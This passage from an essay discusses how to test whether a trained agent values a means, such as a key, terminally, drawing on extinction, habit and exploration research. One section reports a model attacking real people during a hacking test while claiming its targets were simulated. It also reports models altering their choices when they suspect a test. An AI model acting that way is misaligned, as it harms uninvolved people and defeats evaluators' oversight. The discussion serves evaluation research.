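The experiment with diamonds and gold bars was meant to remove this uncertainty. It began with 123 students, who could earn up to €15. The researchers excluded 16 for failing to learn which image went with which reward. Of the 107 who remained, 55 completed two blocks of training in one day and 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. After being told that gold would now cost them money, the students rated both rewards from −5 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant) and went back to the keys for a test in which no rewards appeared.

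As before, longer training didn't significantly reduce people's sensitivity to the change and, if anything, increased it. Of the students with longer training, 77% (40) clearly adjusted, compared with 56% (31) of those with shorter training. If training had built a habit, we would expect the opposite. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the students with more practice understood the task better, and so found the announcement less confusing.

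The ratings fit this explanation, because the students who adjusted less liked gold more. In the two snack experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, people also tended to adjust less if they still liked the food. Changes in hunger were not related to adjustment in this way. So people could report feeling full, as the experimenters intended, and still like the snack enough to work for it.

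Filling up on one snack may also have made the other less appealing. In the data from Pool and colleagues, participants who adjusted little seemed to like the uneaten snack less afterwards than the other participants did, though this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because the measure of adjustment compares the two snacks, someone who had stopped liking both would look as if they had not adjusted.

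Neither side has settled the matter. The money experiment replaced food with money, and the experience of eating too much with an announcement. It had no comparison group that ate snacks, so we can't tell which difference mattered. "Insensitive" also means different things in different studies. The 36 students who adjusted less in the money experiment changed their behaviour about as much, on average, as the *sensitive* groups in the snack experiments. It would therefore be misleading to say that a better procedure cut the share of habitual people from 69% to 34%. Because students could take their time during the test, some may also have had a habit and overridden it, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out.

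Another problem with using these ratings as evidence of belief is that nobody asked the students whether gold now added to their pay or reduced it. They rated how pleasant gold was, which is probably a fair stand-in, because a picture of a gold bar had no value in the experiment except the money it brought. With snacks, a person who still likes the taste of crisps after eating a large bowl of them hasn't misunderstood anything, but the experimenter has failed to make the crisps unwanted. So the money experiment bears on false belief, while the reanalysis bears mostly on whether the end had lost its value.

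Even so, in all three datasets pressing depended on how much people still liked the reward, and the idea that the task builds habits quickly doesn't explain that. The evidence about anxiety is also weaker than it first seemed. Gera and colleagues found only a trend in the same direction, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no effect. Most likely, many of the persistent participants were still pursuing something they wanted, or believed they would be paid for, and some of the others may have had a habit.

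This dispute is about habits. Nobody in it claims that the participants came to want key-pressing or pictures of gold for their own sake, and the percentages don't measure how often a trained agent is mistaken about a door. The only part that applies to trained agents is the reasoning that, unless the tester has shown that the agent knows about a change, its failure to respond may be due to not knowing rather than to a habit or a terminal value.

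### Measuring the belief

The tester should measure belief separately for each agent, because the average can be below the threshold while many individuals are above it. Suppose 100 agents have an average credence of 3% that the door is locked. That is below the 4% threshold, so they seem to have no good reason to fetch the key. But the average would also be 3% if 40 of them had a credence of 7% and the other 60 had almost none. Those 40 would fetch the key because they thought the door might be locked, and a tester who looked only at the average might conclude that all 40 wanted the key for its own sake. Each separately trained neural network should count as an individual, since two networks with the same training but different random starting weights may respond differently to an empty doorway.

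A tester also has to measure belief independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the tester treats fetching the key as proof that the agent misunderstood, no agent could count as persisting with a true belief. The money experiment avoids this problem because the students gave their ratings before the test began.

**Bets and choices.** Asking the agent is the easiest check, but its answer may not match the belief it acts on. A bet gives the agent a stake in the answer, and the tester can set the terms to match the choice about the key. Suppose the agent can have either 4 points for certain or a ticket that pays 100 points if the door is locked. The ticket is worth 100*p* to the agent, so it should take the ticket if its credence is above 4%, which is also when doubt would justify fetching the key. If it takes the 4 points and then fetches the key, doubt about the door is a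 poor explanation. Offering several sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, would show how far the agent's credence is from 4%. This assumes that the agent understands the bet and wants the points.

If the agent can't read a ticket, the tester can build the same bet into the grid. The tester removes the key, leaves the empty doorway in place, and opens a second path to the goal that takes 12 steps and has never had a door. The long path has a certain payoff of 88, and the doorway still has an expected payoff of 92 − 100*p*. If the agent walks straight through the doorway when there is no key, but detours to fetch the key whenever there is one, it evidently expects to get through without the key. It must therefore be fetching the key for some other reason.

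If the agent takes the long path instead, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may doubt that the doorway is open or may never have tried going that way. The agent also needs to have seen paths of both lengths in training, or the new layout may confuse it. The tester should run this check on a copy of the agent, or with learning switched off, because a single trip through the doorway could correct the belief the tester is trying to measure.

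The timing of the check matters because a belief can change between the check and the choice. De Wit and colleagues asked after the test, so the students had to remember what they had believed. By then, any student who had ignored the signal for the disconnected wrist had found out that no shock followed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues collected their ratings before the test, which is better, but a student who understood the announcement might still have lost track of it when the familiar image appeared.

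The best time to check is when the agent reaches the square where the two routes divide. But a question then can remind the agent that the door has gone, and so change what it does next. A tester can allow for this by asking on a random half of the runs and comparing how often the agent fetches the key with and without the question. If it fetches the key much less often after being asked, it probably knew about the door but wasn't using the knowledge. That would be a lapse rather than a false belief, and still wouldn't suggest that the agent wants the key for its own sake.

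If the agent is a neural network, the tester may be able to check what it believes without asking it. Bush and colleagues decoded a Sokoban agent's plans from its internal activity, and a tester could similarly train a classifier to tell from a network's activity whether the agent is facing a locked door or an open doorway. The tester would then apply the classifier at the square where the routes divide. The network may not use this information even if its activity contains it, so the tester should also alter the activity and see whether the route changes, as Bush and colleagues did with plans.

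Even a perfect set of checks would rule out only one of the four rival explanations, a false belief about the payoff. In the earlier illustrative figures, an agent with an instrumental value persists 67% of the time when the four causes are independent. Removing the 0.3 chance of a false belief would lower this to 52%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.4 to 1.8, and the probability that an agent that fetches the key has a terminal value would rise from 0.26 to 0.31.

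### When an AI model suspects a test

AI models can answer questions about what they believe, but their answers need checking against what they do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

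This makes it harder to explain bad behaviour by a false belief. The model's direct answers may not have reflected the belief it was acting on, or its reasoning about a simulation may have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, in the key example, if an agent says the door is locked when the open doorway is in plain view and there is no good reason for doubt, the tester shouldn't accept the statement as a full explanation for the detour.

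A model that suspects a test may also take the announcement that the door has gone as part of a staged scenario, and act as if the door were still there. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during automated audits. It judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

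A model's doubts about what it has been told could skew a persistence test in either direction. Disbelief could make it fetch a key it has no other use for. But a model that suspects a test might leave behind a key it does want, because it has guessed what the tester hopes to see. Stopping would then no longer be good evidence against a terminal value. A tester can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

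## Allowing for learned value that fades slowly

An agent can see that the door is gone and still fetch the key, because its stored estimate of the key's value changes only when it acts on that estimate and gets a result, and then perhaps only a little. Psychologists use *extinction* to mean the decline of a learned response when the outcome that supported it no longer follows. Partway through extinction, an agent that wants the key only as a means can behave exactly like one that wants it for its own sake.

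The example needs a small change to show this, because an agent that keeps fetching the key after the door has gone still gets rewarded. Suppose the door stays, but the tester ends every run as soon as the agent picks up the key. The key is 5 steps from the start, so the agent loses 5 points by fetching it. The goal is 7 steps past the key and reaching it used to earn 57 points, so the agent has learned to value holding the key at 50 points, ten times what it loses by fetching it. An exit at the start lets the agent leave without losing any points, so every trip to the key now wastes 5 points.

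### How quickly an estimate falls

Many learning programs revise a stored estimate by this rule:

new value = old value + α × (what the agent received − old value)

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. With α at 0.1, the agent expects 50 on its first unpaid trip and receives nothing, so its estimate falls by 5, to 45. On the next trip it falls by 4.5, to 40.5. After *n* unpaid trips the estimate is:

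50 × (1 − α)^*n*

The agent has no reason to go on once its estimate is below 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is 5.5 after 21 trips and 4.9 after 22.

| Learning rate | Estimate after 4 unpaid trips | Unpaid trips before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 32.8 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 48.0 | 230 |
| 0 | 50 | It never stops |

The starting value matters much less than the learning rate. If the key had been worth 500 points, the agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would make 44 trips, only twice as many as before. So a low learning rate can explain thousands of unrewarded trips, but a large past reward can't by itself. The agent also makes more trips when it loses fewer points on each one. With the original starting value and a loss of 1 point per trip, it would make 38 trips. If it lost nothing, it would never have a reason to stop, because its estimate shrinks without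 reaching zero.

The tester sees only the agent's choices, which can stay the same while the estimate falls sharply. An agent that always picks the better option by its own estimate stops after 22 unrewarded trips. Other agents usually pick the better option, but not always. If the agent instead fetches the key with probability σ(estimate − 5), where σ is the logistic function from earlier, it is still 99% likely to go after 15 unrewarded trips. The probability is 75% after 20 trips, 20% after 25 and 5% after 30. A tester who counted an agent as persistent for fetching the key in at least half of the first 20 runs would almost certainly count this one, although it had lost nearly nine tenths of its learned value by the end of those runs.

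### Networks that have stopped learning

A learning rate of zero is normal for a neural network in use, because developers usually train a network, freeze its weights and then deploy it. Outcomes that are worse than expected no longer change the weights, so the network's learned values are the same on its ten-thousandth run as on its first.

A frozen network can still adapt within its *context*, the recent information it carries along or can read as it works. A language model, for example, can read its earlier attempts in the same conversation and conclude that the key achieves nothing. But it loses that lesson when a new conversation begins, unless someone saves the record and supplies it again. Suppose that in each of 1,000 new conversations, a model fetches the key three times and then gives up. A tester would record perfect persistence by scoring only the first attempt in each conversation,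 and none by scoring only the tenth. The tester should therefore put many attempts into one context, and show the model what each attempt used up and what it earned.

The tester could also switch learning back on, but the result would be hard to interpret. Training pushes the weights towards whatever earns more points, so it will tend to remove trips to the key if they lower the score, whether the network valued the key as a means or for its own sake. Seeing the trips stop would therefore tell the tester little about what the network valued before.

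### How a loss passes back along a chain

Value can also fade slowly because the agent finds the goal missing several steps after it uses the means. Suppose the agent can again pick up the key, open the door, and walk to where the goal used to be, but the goal is gone. Many programs revise the estimate for each step towards the estimate for the next step rather than towards the final result.

With a learning rate of 1, the first run without a reward wipes out the value of walking to the goal. Opening the door keeps its value after that run, because the walk still had a high value when the agent opened the door. The second run wipes out the value of opening the door, and only the third wipes out the value of the key.

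Learned value fades more slowly at lower learning rates. If all three estimates start equal and we ignore the step penalty, at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for the walk to the goal falls to a tenth of its old value after 22 complete runs, the estimate for the door after 38, and the estimate for the key after 52. At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for the key takes about 530 runs to fall that far.

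Partway through, the agent can closely resemble one that wants the key for its own sake. After 22 runs, the last step has lost 90% of its value and the key only 38%. The agent may then stop walking to the goal but keep collecting the key, which it no longer uses for anything. A tester who keeps watching should see the agent drop the steps in order, starting with the last. Some programs avoid the delay by crediting every step with the run's total result, and an agent that plans can avoid it by working out that the key is no longer useful without the goal.

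### Why rarely paid responses last longest

Under the update rule, an agent should more easily give up a means that led to the goal only some of the time, because its learned value was lower to begin with. If the key had led to the goal on half of the runs, its value would have settled around 25, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the agent would stop after 16 unrewarded trips instead of 22.

Experiments usually find the reverse. Animals and people rewarded only some of the time tend to keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. According to Gallistel's *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (2025), the effect is proportional: when only one training trial in ten is rewarded, it takes ten times as many unrewarded trials in a row to extinguish the response.

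The effect is less dependable when one individual learns about both reliable and unreliable rewards. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, compare two such experiments with opposite results. In the first, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard either a clicker or a tone, and each sound called for a different lever. One lever always produced food after enough correct presses, and the other did so half the time. The rats showed the usual effect. In the second, by Svartdal, people saw one of two coloured lights and had to answer a two-button sequence with its opposite, whichever colour they saw. They kept responding longer to the colour that had brought the more reliable reward.

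Lowe and colleagues' model of the brain processes involved reproduces both results. In the model, an agent that often goes unrewarded learns to expect no reward and to respond anyway. When rewards stop altogether, that expectation can favour the rarely rewarded response, but only if different responses are available. The rats had two correct levers to choose between, while the people had one correct answer. The two studies also differed in species, task and reward, so the model offers only a possible explanation. A tester who gives one agent several means, each rewarded at its own rate, shouldn't assume that the agent will persist longest with the one rewarded least often.

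### Noticing that the payoff has stopped

A simple explanation of the usual effect is that an agent used to frequent failure needs more failures to notice a change. If each trip used to succeed with probability *p* and nothing has changed, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the number of failures needed to bring this chance below 5%.

| How often trips used to pay off | Failures in a row | Payments the agent would have expected in that time |
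|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 5 | 2.5 |
| A tenth of the time | 29 | 2.9 |
| A hundredth of the time | 299 | 3.0 |

In every row except the top one, the agent has missed about three expected rewards, which takes much longer when a reward comes only once in a hundred trips. An agent in the bottom row that still fetches the key after 200 failures isn't being stubborn or slow, because a run that bad would happen 13% of the time even if nothing had changed.

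A run of failures that would be unlikely without a change can still leave the agent less than 95% certain that a change has happened. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the payments have stopped. If half of its trips used to pay off, five failures in a row raise this only to about 24%, and it takes 11 to pass 95%. An agent that has met frequent changes will start with a higher estimate and need fewer failures. Gallistel cites experiments in which the relative payoffs of two options changed often, and the animals adjusted abruptly, about as fast as a good statistician could have detected the changes.

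His own model works this way. In it, the brain keeps a record of when events happened, searches it for the point at which the rate of reward changed, and estimates the new rate only from what came after that point. The model detects a change when the odds against "nothing has changed" reach about 100 to 1. In simulations with reward on 75%, 50%, 33% and 10% of training trials, it predicted well how long pigeons in an older experiment had taken to stop.

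Gallistel also objects to all models that lower a value slightly at each unrewarded trial. He argues that a missing reward has no physical effect on the senses, so it can act as an event only if the animal expected the reward at a definite time. Often there is no such time. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, rats received shocks at random moments. To apply the update rule, Rescorla and Allan Wagner divided the session into imaginary two-minute trials and assumed that 40% of them contained one shock and the rest none. In fact, two minutes could contain anywhere from zero to three shocks. If we slice the session more finely, the number of shocks stays the same while the number of empty slices grows without limit, so the estimated probability of a shock falls towards zero. The estimate therefore depends on the length of the slices, and nothing in the rat's experience determines that length.

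This is a good reason not to expect a rat or a person to follow the update rule's curve. It is a much weaker objection to the key example, where each run has a clear end and the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. An agent programmed with the update rule uses it, whatever brains do. The reversed effect in people is also hard for Gallistel's account to explain, because an agent that kept a separate record for each coloured light should have taken longer to notice the change for the light that was rewarded less often.

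### McClelland against Allport

The main early dispute about functional autonomy was about extinction. David McClelland's 1942 reply to Allport states its thesis in its title, "Functional autonomy of motives as an extinction phenomenon". On this view, Allport's animals were still losing old habits and had not acquired new motives, and the experimenters had stopped watching too soon.

In 1937 Allport granted that a conditioned reflex "readily dies out" unless the original reward sometimes follows, but he claimed many exceptions in human life. One was a lifelong phobia that starts with a single accident or battle. Another was workers who had sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended. But people with phobias tend to avoid what they fear, so they may seldom have the harmless encounters that would weaken the fear. Allport also doesn't say how long the workers kept up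 the pace, so they may have been slowing down too gradually for anyone to notice.

Allport's best animal evidence is hard to judge for a similar reason. Olson's rats were still cleaning their ears a month after the experiment began, but extinction depends on how many times an animal acts without result, not on how many days pass. If a rat cleaned its ears 20 times a day, it made about 600 attempts in a month. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value ten times the effort involved, it should have stopped after 230. The extra persistence doesn't clearly support Allport, because cleaning takes a rat almost no effort and may feel good in itself, so the habit could easily last longer.

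The philosopher Peter Bertocci also challenged Allport, who replied in 1940 that it was more reasonable to take a motive at face value until someone proved that an instinct or an infantile fixation lay behind it. This is a fair answer to a psychoanalyst, but it doesn't answer McClelland's point, because a half-extinguished habit can persist without a hidden motive. Another critic, Benjamin Wolman, wrote in 1960 that evidence was accumulating against the sharp line Allport drew between the motives of adults and those of children and animals.

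Allport gave his fullest answer in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), which divides functional autonomy into two kinds. *Perseverative* autonomy covers addictions, routines and the persistent rats. A McGraw Hill textbook outline defines it as the tendency of certain basic behaviours to continue without reinforcement, but Allport wrote only that such a mechanism sustains itself "at least for a time". *Propriate* autonomy covers the interests and values that make up a person's sense of self, and Allport now considered it the important kind.

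The division protects his theory but makes it harder to support and test. He had experiments for the perseverative kind, which he now treated as the lesser one, but mostly observation and anecdote for the propriate kind. He also excluded ordinary habits from functional autonomy and admitted that no simple test separates autonomous motives from the rest. He did suggest that an autonomous motive leads a person to seek new goals, which is a better sign than persistence. A banker who once went to sea for wages and now plans voyages he has never made is doing more than repeating an old response. A fading value estimate for one corner of a grid wouldn't lead an agent to look for keys where it had never found one, though an estimate that had spread to anything that looks like a key might.

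### Why extinguished responses come back

Extinguished responses often return without any further training. So even if McClelland was right, a tester can't simply wait and classify a response as instrumental if it disappears and terminal if it never does.

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, using rats that had learned to freeze at a tone because a shock followed it. The next day, all the rats heard the tone 24 times. One group received no more shocks. A second received them on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third received them on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks came closer together before they stopped. No group received a shock in the last nine trials. In one experiment, the researchers tested the rats 30 days later. In a second, with other rats, they gave two shocks without a tone the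 day after these trials and tested the rats a day later. The figures show the share of the tone that the rats spent frozen.

| How the shocks ended | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Becoming rarer | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Becoming more frequent, then stopping | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

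The month's wait had only a small effect, but the reminder shocks brought the fear back strongly, except in the rats whose shocks had become rarer. Some of that fear was probably of the box rather than the tone, since the groups also differed in how much they froze before the tone began.

Simple update models treat extinction as unlearning, so they can't explain how the value comes back. Gershman and colleagues propose that a sudden end to the shocks is so surprising that the animal treats it as a new situation and stores a separate memory for it. The old memory survives, and the animal uses it again when circumstances seem to have changed back. If the shocks tail off, each surprise is smaller, so the animal revises the old memory instead of starting a new one. The total number of shocks can't explain the result, because both groups that received shocks during extinction had five. On Gallistel's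 simpler account, once time has passed or something else has changed, the animal acts on the possibility that the old conditions are back.

Even the update rule can make the agent resume fetching the key if the surroundings change. In Rescorla and Wagner's version, the agent adds up the values of everything present and uses each error to adjust all of them. Suppose the tester paints the floor red for the unpaid runs. The key starts at 50 and the red floor at 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 for each, both fall by a tenth of their total on every trip. After 11 trips the total is down to 4.3, so the agent stops. By then the key is still worth about 27, and the red floor about −23. The agent has learned that keys on red floors are useless, but it has kept over half of the key's learned value, so it fetches the key again when the tester brings back the old floor.

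An agent with a purely instrumental value can stop and start again, and so can one with a terminal value if the cost of the trip changes. To check whether an estimate has faded, the tester should keep the surroundings as they were in training and repeat the test after a pause. Ending the payments gradually may make the agent less likely to start again, but it also makes the end harder to notice, so the test would have to run longer.

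### How long to test, and what to look for

The tester needs to allow enough unrewarded trips to the key for the agent to notice the change and for its estimate of the key's value to fade. For both, the tester has to count trips rather than runs, because an agent that leaves by the exit learns nothing new about the key.

The time an estimate takes to fade depends on the learning rate, which the tester can measure by changing some other payoff and seeing how quickly the agent adjusts. The learning rate is about 0.1 if the agent takes 7 trips to close half the gap between the old value and the new one, and about 0.01 if it takes 69. How quickly the agent first learned to fetch the key is a poor guide to how quickly the estimate will fade. Gallistel points out that animals need the same number of rewards to learn a response whether every trial pays or only some do, but how often trials pay greatly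 affects how long the animals take to stop responding.

The minimum number of trips an agent needs to notice the change is roughly three divided by the old reward rate. If the key used to lead to a reward on one trip in a hundred, that minimum is about 300 trips, so a test of 50 is too short whatever the learning rate. Since both figures are rough, it makes sense to run the test for at least twice the longer one.

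The shape of the decline is more informative than the moment the agent stops, but the tester can see it only by measuring how much the agent is willing to pay. One way is to pause after every ten unpaid trips, make copies of the agent with learning switched off, and place the key at different distances to find the longest trip each copy will make. Suppose one agent values the key only as a means, and another also values it at 8 points for its own sake. With a learning rate of 0.1, the most they would pay changes like this:

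| Unpaid trips | Key valued only as a means | Key also worth 8 points for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 58 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 8.7 |

After 20 trips, both agents still give up 5 points to fetch the key, so a simple count can't separate them. After 40, the number of points the first agent will give up is falling toward zero, while the second agent's is levelling off at 8. An agent that hasn't yet noticed the change will give up nearly the full amount until it suddenly stops. A frozen network shows no decline from one fresh run to the next, so the tester can't infer from the lack of decline why it wants the key.

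Persistence is stronger evidence of a terminal value if the test is long enough to rule out slow fading. In the earlier illustration, with false belief already ruled out, the chance that an agent with an instrumental value persists falls from 52% to 32%. This raises the likelihood ratio from 1.8 to 3.0 and the probability that the agent values the key terminally from 0.31 to 0.43.

The tester should be slow to decide that a decline has levelled off, because an agent may hold several estimates that fade at different speeds. If 10 of the key's 50 points fade at a learning rate of 0.001, then once the other 40 have gone, the number of points the agent will give up for the key drops only from 10 to 9.5 over the next 50 trips, which looks like a terminal value. It would take nearly 700 trips to fall below the 5 points needed to get the key.

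## Checking whether the agent has ever tried the alternative

An agent may also keep fetching the key because fetching it still works. In the original version of the example, the goal remains after the door is gone, so nothing lowers the agent's estimate of the key's value, however fast the agent learns. The direct route would now yield 92, but an agent that relies on stored values can discover this only by taking that route.

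### Why the estimate stays put

Suppose the agent tried the direct route early in training, found the door locked and lost 8 points for the wasted steps. It now estimates the direct route at −8 and the key route at 88. After the door is removed, the agent keeps taking the key route and receives the 88 it expects, so the prediction error is zero. The update rule changes only the estimate for the route the agent took, so both estimates are still the same after ten thousand runs.

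The agent walks through the doorway on every run, but always with the key, so it learns nothing about being there without it. Many programs store a separate estimate for each situation, and standing in the doorway with the key is a different situation from standing there without it. That distinction was useful while the door was locked.

This explanation overlaps with false belief, but showing the agent the open doorway would correct only the false belief. The agent's stored estimate for going that way would still date from when the door was locked.

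### How rarely exploration finds the way

Most learning programs do some *exploration*, which means they sometimes choose an action they don't currently rate best and learn what it now leads to. In a common scheme, the agent picks an action at random on a small share of its moves. If it does this on 5% of moves and can go up, down, left or right, it takes each action it doesn't rate best 1.25% of the time.

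A single random step towards the doorway achieves little, because on the next move the agent follows its estimates back towards the key. If crossing where the door stood takes three unfavoured moves in a row, the chance of getting across is 0.0125³, or about two in a million, per attempt.

| Unfavoured moves needed in a row | Chance per attempt | Average attempts before one success |
|---|---|---|
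| 1 | 1.25% | 80 |
| 2 | 0.016% | 6,400 |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 512,000 |

If the agent makes one attempt per run, a tester who watches 10,000 runs has about a 2% chance of seeing it cross. And one crossing wouldn't change its behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, a payoff of 92 raises the estimate for the direct route from −8 to 2, and it takes 31 crossings to bring the estimate above 88. At this rate of exploration, 31 crossings would take about 16 million runs.

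Exploring on 20% of moves would raise the chance of a crossing to one in 8,000 attempts, but the agent would waste many more steps. How the agent explores matters more than how often. If it chose one of the two routes at random on 5% of runs and followed it to the end, it would take the direct route once every 40 runs on average. An agent that always picks its highest-rated action, as many networks do once deployed, never takes the direct route.

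So the tester should first check the agent's record for how often it has crossed without the key since the door was removed. Earlier attempts don't help, because they taught the agent that the direct route fails. If an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has crossed 200 times since the removal, earned 92 each time and still fetches the key, lack of experience doesn't explain why. If it has never crossed without the key since then, it could still be fetching the key because it hasn't learned that it can cross without it.

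### When it makes sense to stop trying

A better learner can get stuck too. Economists study this with *two-armed bandits*, imaginary slot machines with two levers whose payoffs the player can learn only by pulling them. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the idea to a seller who doesn't know how well goods will sell at each of two prices. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth. After a run of bad luck at one price, the seller may sensibly switch to the other. From then on, the seller gets no more sales figures for the abandoned price, so nothing can correct a wrong impression of it. This is known as *incomplete learning*.

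The key example shows where such a learner stops. Suppose the agent has *N* runs left, counting this one, and knows that the door is either locked on all of them or gone on all of them. One trip down the direct route will settle the matter. If the door is locked, the trip earns −8 instead of 88, a loss of 96. If the door has gone, the agent gains 4 points on this run and on every run after it. With *p* again as its credence that the door is locked, the trip is worth making when:

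4*N* × (1 − *p*) > 96*p*, which simplifies to *p* < *N*/(*N* + 24)

| Runs left | The agent should try the direct route if its credence that the door is locked is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% |

With one run left, this is the 4% threshold from before. With many runs left, it makes sense to try the direct route even when it will probably fail. But an agent that is 99% sure the door is locked, and has 1,000 runs left, should still fetch the key. Doing so scores 88 points whether or not the door is locked, so the agent's credence stays at 99% and it never tries the direct route. It may lose 4 points on every run without making any mistake in reasoning.

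Less careful learners stop trying alternatives much sooner. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that repeating what has worked biases a learner against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. They called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid. Fujikawa points out in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that the cat would then avoid cold stoves too.

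Suppose 1,000 learners can choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 11 or −9 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Each learner starts with an estimate of 0 for the risky option, has a learning rate of 0.5 and stops choosing it once the estimate falls below 0. About 500 of them lose on their first try, which takes their estimate to −4.5, and they never go back. About 750 have stopped after two tries, and about 875 after three. All of them will eventually stop, because two losses in a row push even the highest possible estimate below 0. Learners who overrate the gamble keep playing and correct their estimate, but those who underrate it enough to stop get no more evidence that could correct theirs.

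Unlike these learners' estimates, the key agent's low estimate of the direct route was accurate when it formed and only later went out of date. But it goes uncorrected for the same reason theirs do.

Few agents give up an option as completely as the learners in the gamble do. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias persists even when a learner only chooses an option less often after forming a poor opinion of it. It also shows that most Bayesian learners in this position underestimate the option's value, even though they draw the right conclusions from what they have seen. A little exploration therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

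Denrell and March found that the bias is weaker in learners that adapt slowly, adapt imprecisely or remember less reliably, because they are slower to give up on an alternative after a bad start. But these learners also stay longer with options that really are poor. A low learning rate makes an agent slow to drop a means that no longer brings reward, but it can also keep the agent from dropping a good alternative too early.

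People don't always show the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert gave people choices whose payoffs kept changing. The typical participant did not learn to avoid the risky option, and choices depended on how likely the payoffs were to change. This suggests experience of change may give a learner reason to go back and check. An agent trained in grids where doors come and go might learn to do the same, but one that met a locked door on every training run has had no reason to.

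An agent can also fail to notice that the alternative is new. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports an experiment in which people developed a similar bias because they attended to only some features of the things they were sorting. If the key agent attends only to whether it is holding the key, it will treat an empty doorway and a locked door as the same obstacle, and its failures at the locked door will lower its expectations of a doorway it has never tried.

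### Animals that never find out

The best-known demonstrations come from *avoidance learning*, in which an animal learns to avoid something unpleasant by acting on a warning. In experiments that Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne published in 1953, a dog stood in one half of a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor gave the dog a strong shock unless it had already jumped into the other half. The dogs soon learned to jump in time. After the experimenters turned off the shock, many kept jumping for 200 trials or more, and they tended to jump faster over time.

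Successful avoidance kept these dogs from discovering that the danger had gone, yet by the persistence criterion they had come to value jumping for its own sake. A hungry rat whose lever stops delivering food notices the missing food the next time it presses. A dog that always jumps in time feels no shock whether the shocker is on or off. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so each jump gives the dog no evidence about whether the shocker is still on, just as each trip to the key gives the agent no evidence about the door.

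*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which rodents learned to avoid a shock that no longer existed. At first, a shock came about ten seconds after a light turned on, and the animals couldn't escape it. The experimenters then let them jump to a safe compartment and switched off the shock at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although jumping had never spared them a shock. They kept jumping early for many more trials, then gradually jumped later. After 270 trials, they were staying in the original compartment past the time when the shock used to come.

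Moutoussis and colleagues explain the persistence and its slow end with a model that stores a value for each moment between the light and the shock. Early shocks give all these moments bad values. An animal that jumps at once never reaches the later moments, so their values stay bad. But now and then it jumps a little late and passes unharmed through a moment it had been avoiding. The value of that moment improves slightly, so the animal is more likely to wait that long again.

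This also explains why the rodents discovered the change within a few hundred trials while the key agent might need millions. A rodent learns something by dawdling for a few seconds, but the key agent has to make three unlikely moves in a row before it learns anything useful about the direct route. A tester should therefore ask whether a small slip would reveal the change, because an agent that can discover it only by abandoning its routine could persist almost indefinitely.

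An agent can persist in a behavior even after it has tried the alternative. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes a strain of laboratory rat, the WKY, that avoids shocks almost perfectly and so has little chance to notice when they stop. Some of these rats did respond less by the end of a session without shocks, but they responded again on the first trial of the next session. This doesn't mean they valued the response for its own sake, because extinguished responses often return after a break. But it does mean that experiencing safety once may not be enough to end the behavior.

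### Making the agent try it

The remedy is to give the agent experience of the alternative and then repeat the test. Therapists already do this with people. In *exposure with response prevention*, which Moutoussis and colleagues describe as the first-line treatment for adult obsessive-compulsive disorder in England, patients enter a situation they fear without taking their usual precautions. If no harm follows, they have evidence they could not get while taking those precautions.

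A tester can do something similar with the key, for example by walling off its corner so that the agent has to take the direct route from start to finish. If the agent just pushes against the wall at first, the tester will have to steer it through the doorway. After enough rewarded trips, the tester takes down the wall and sees which way the agent goes.

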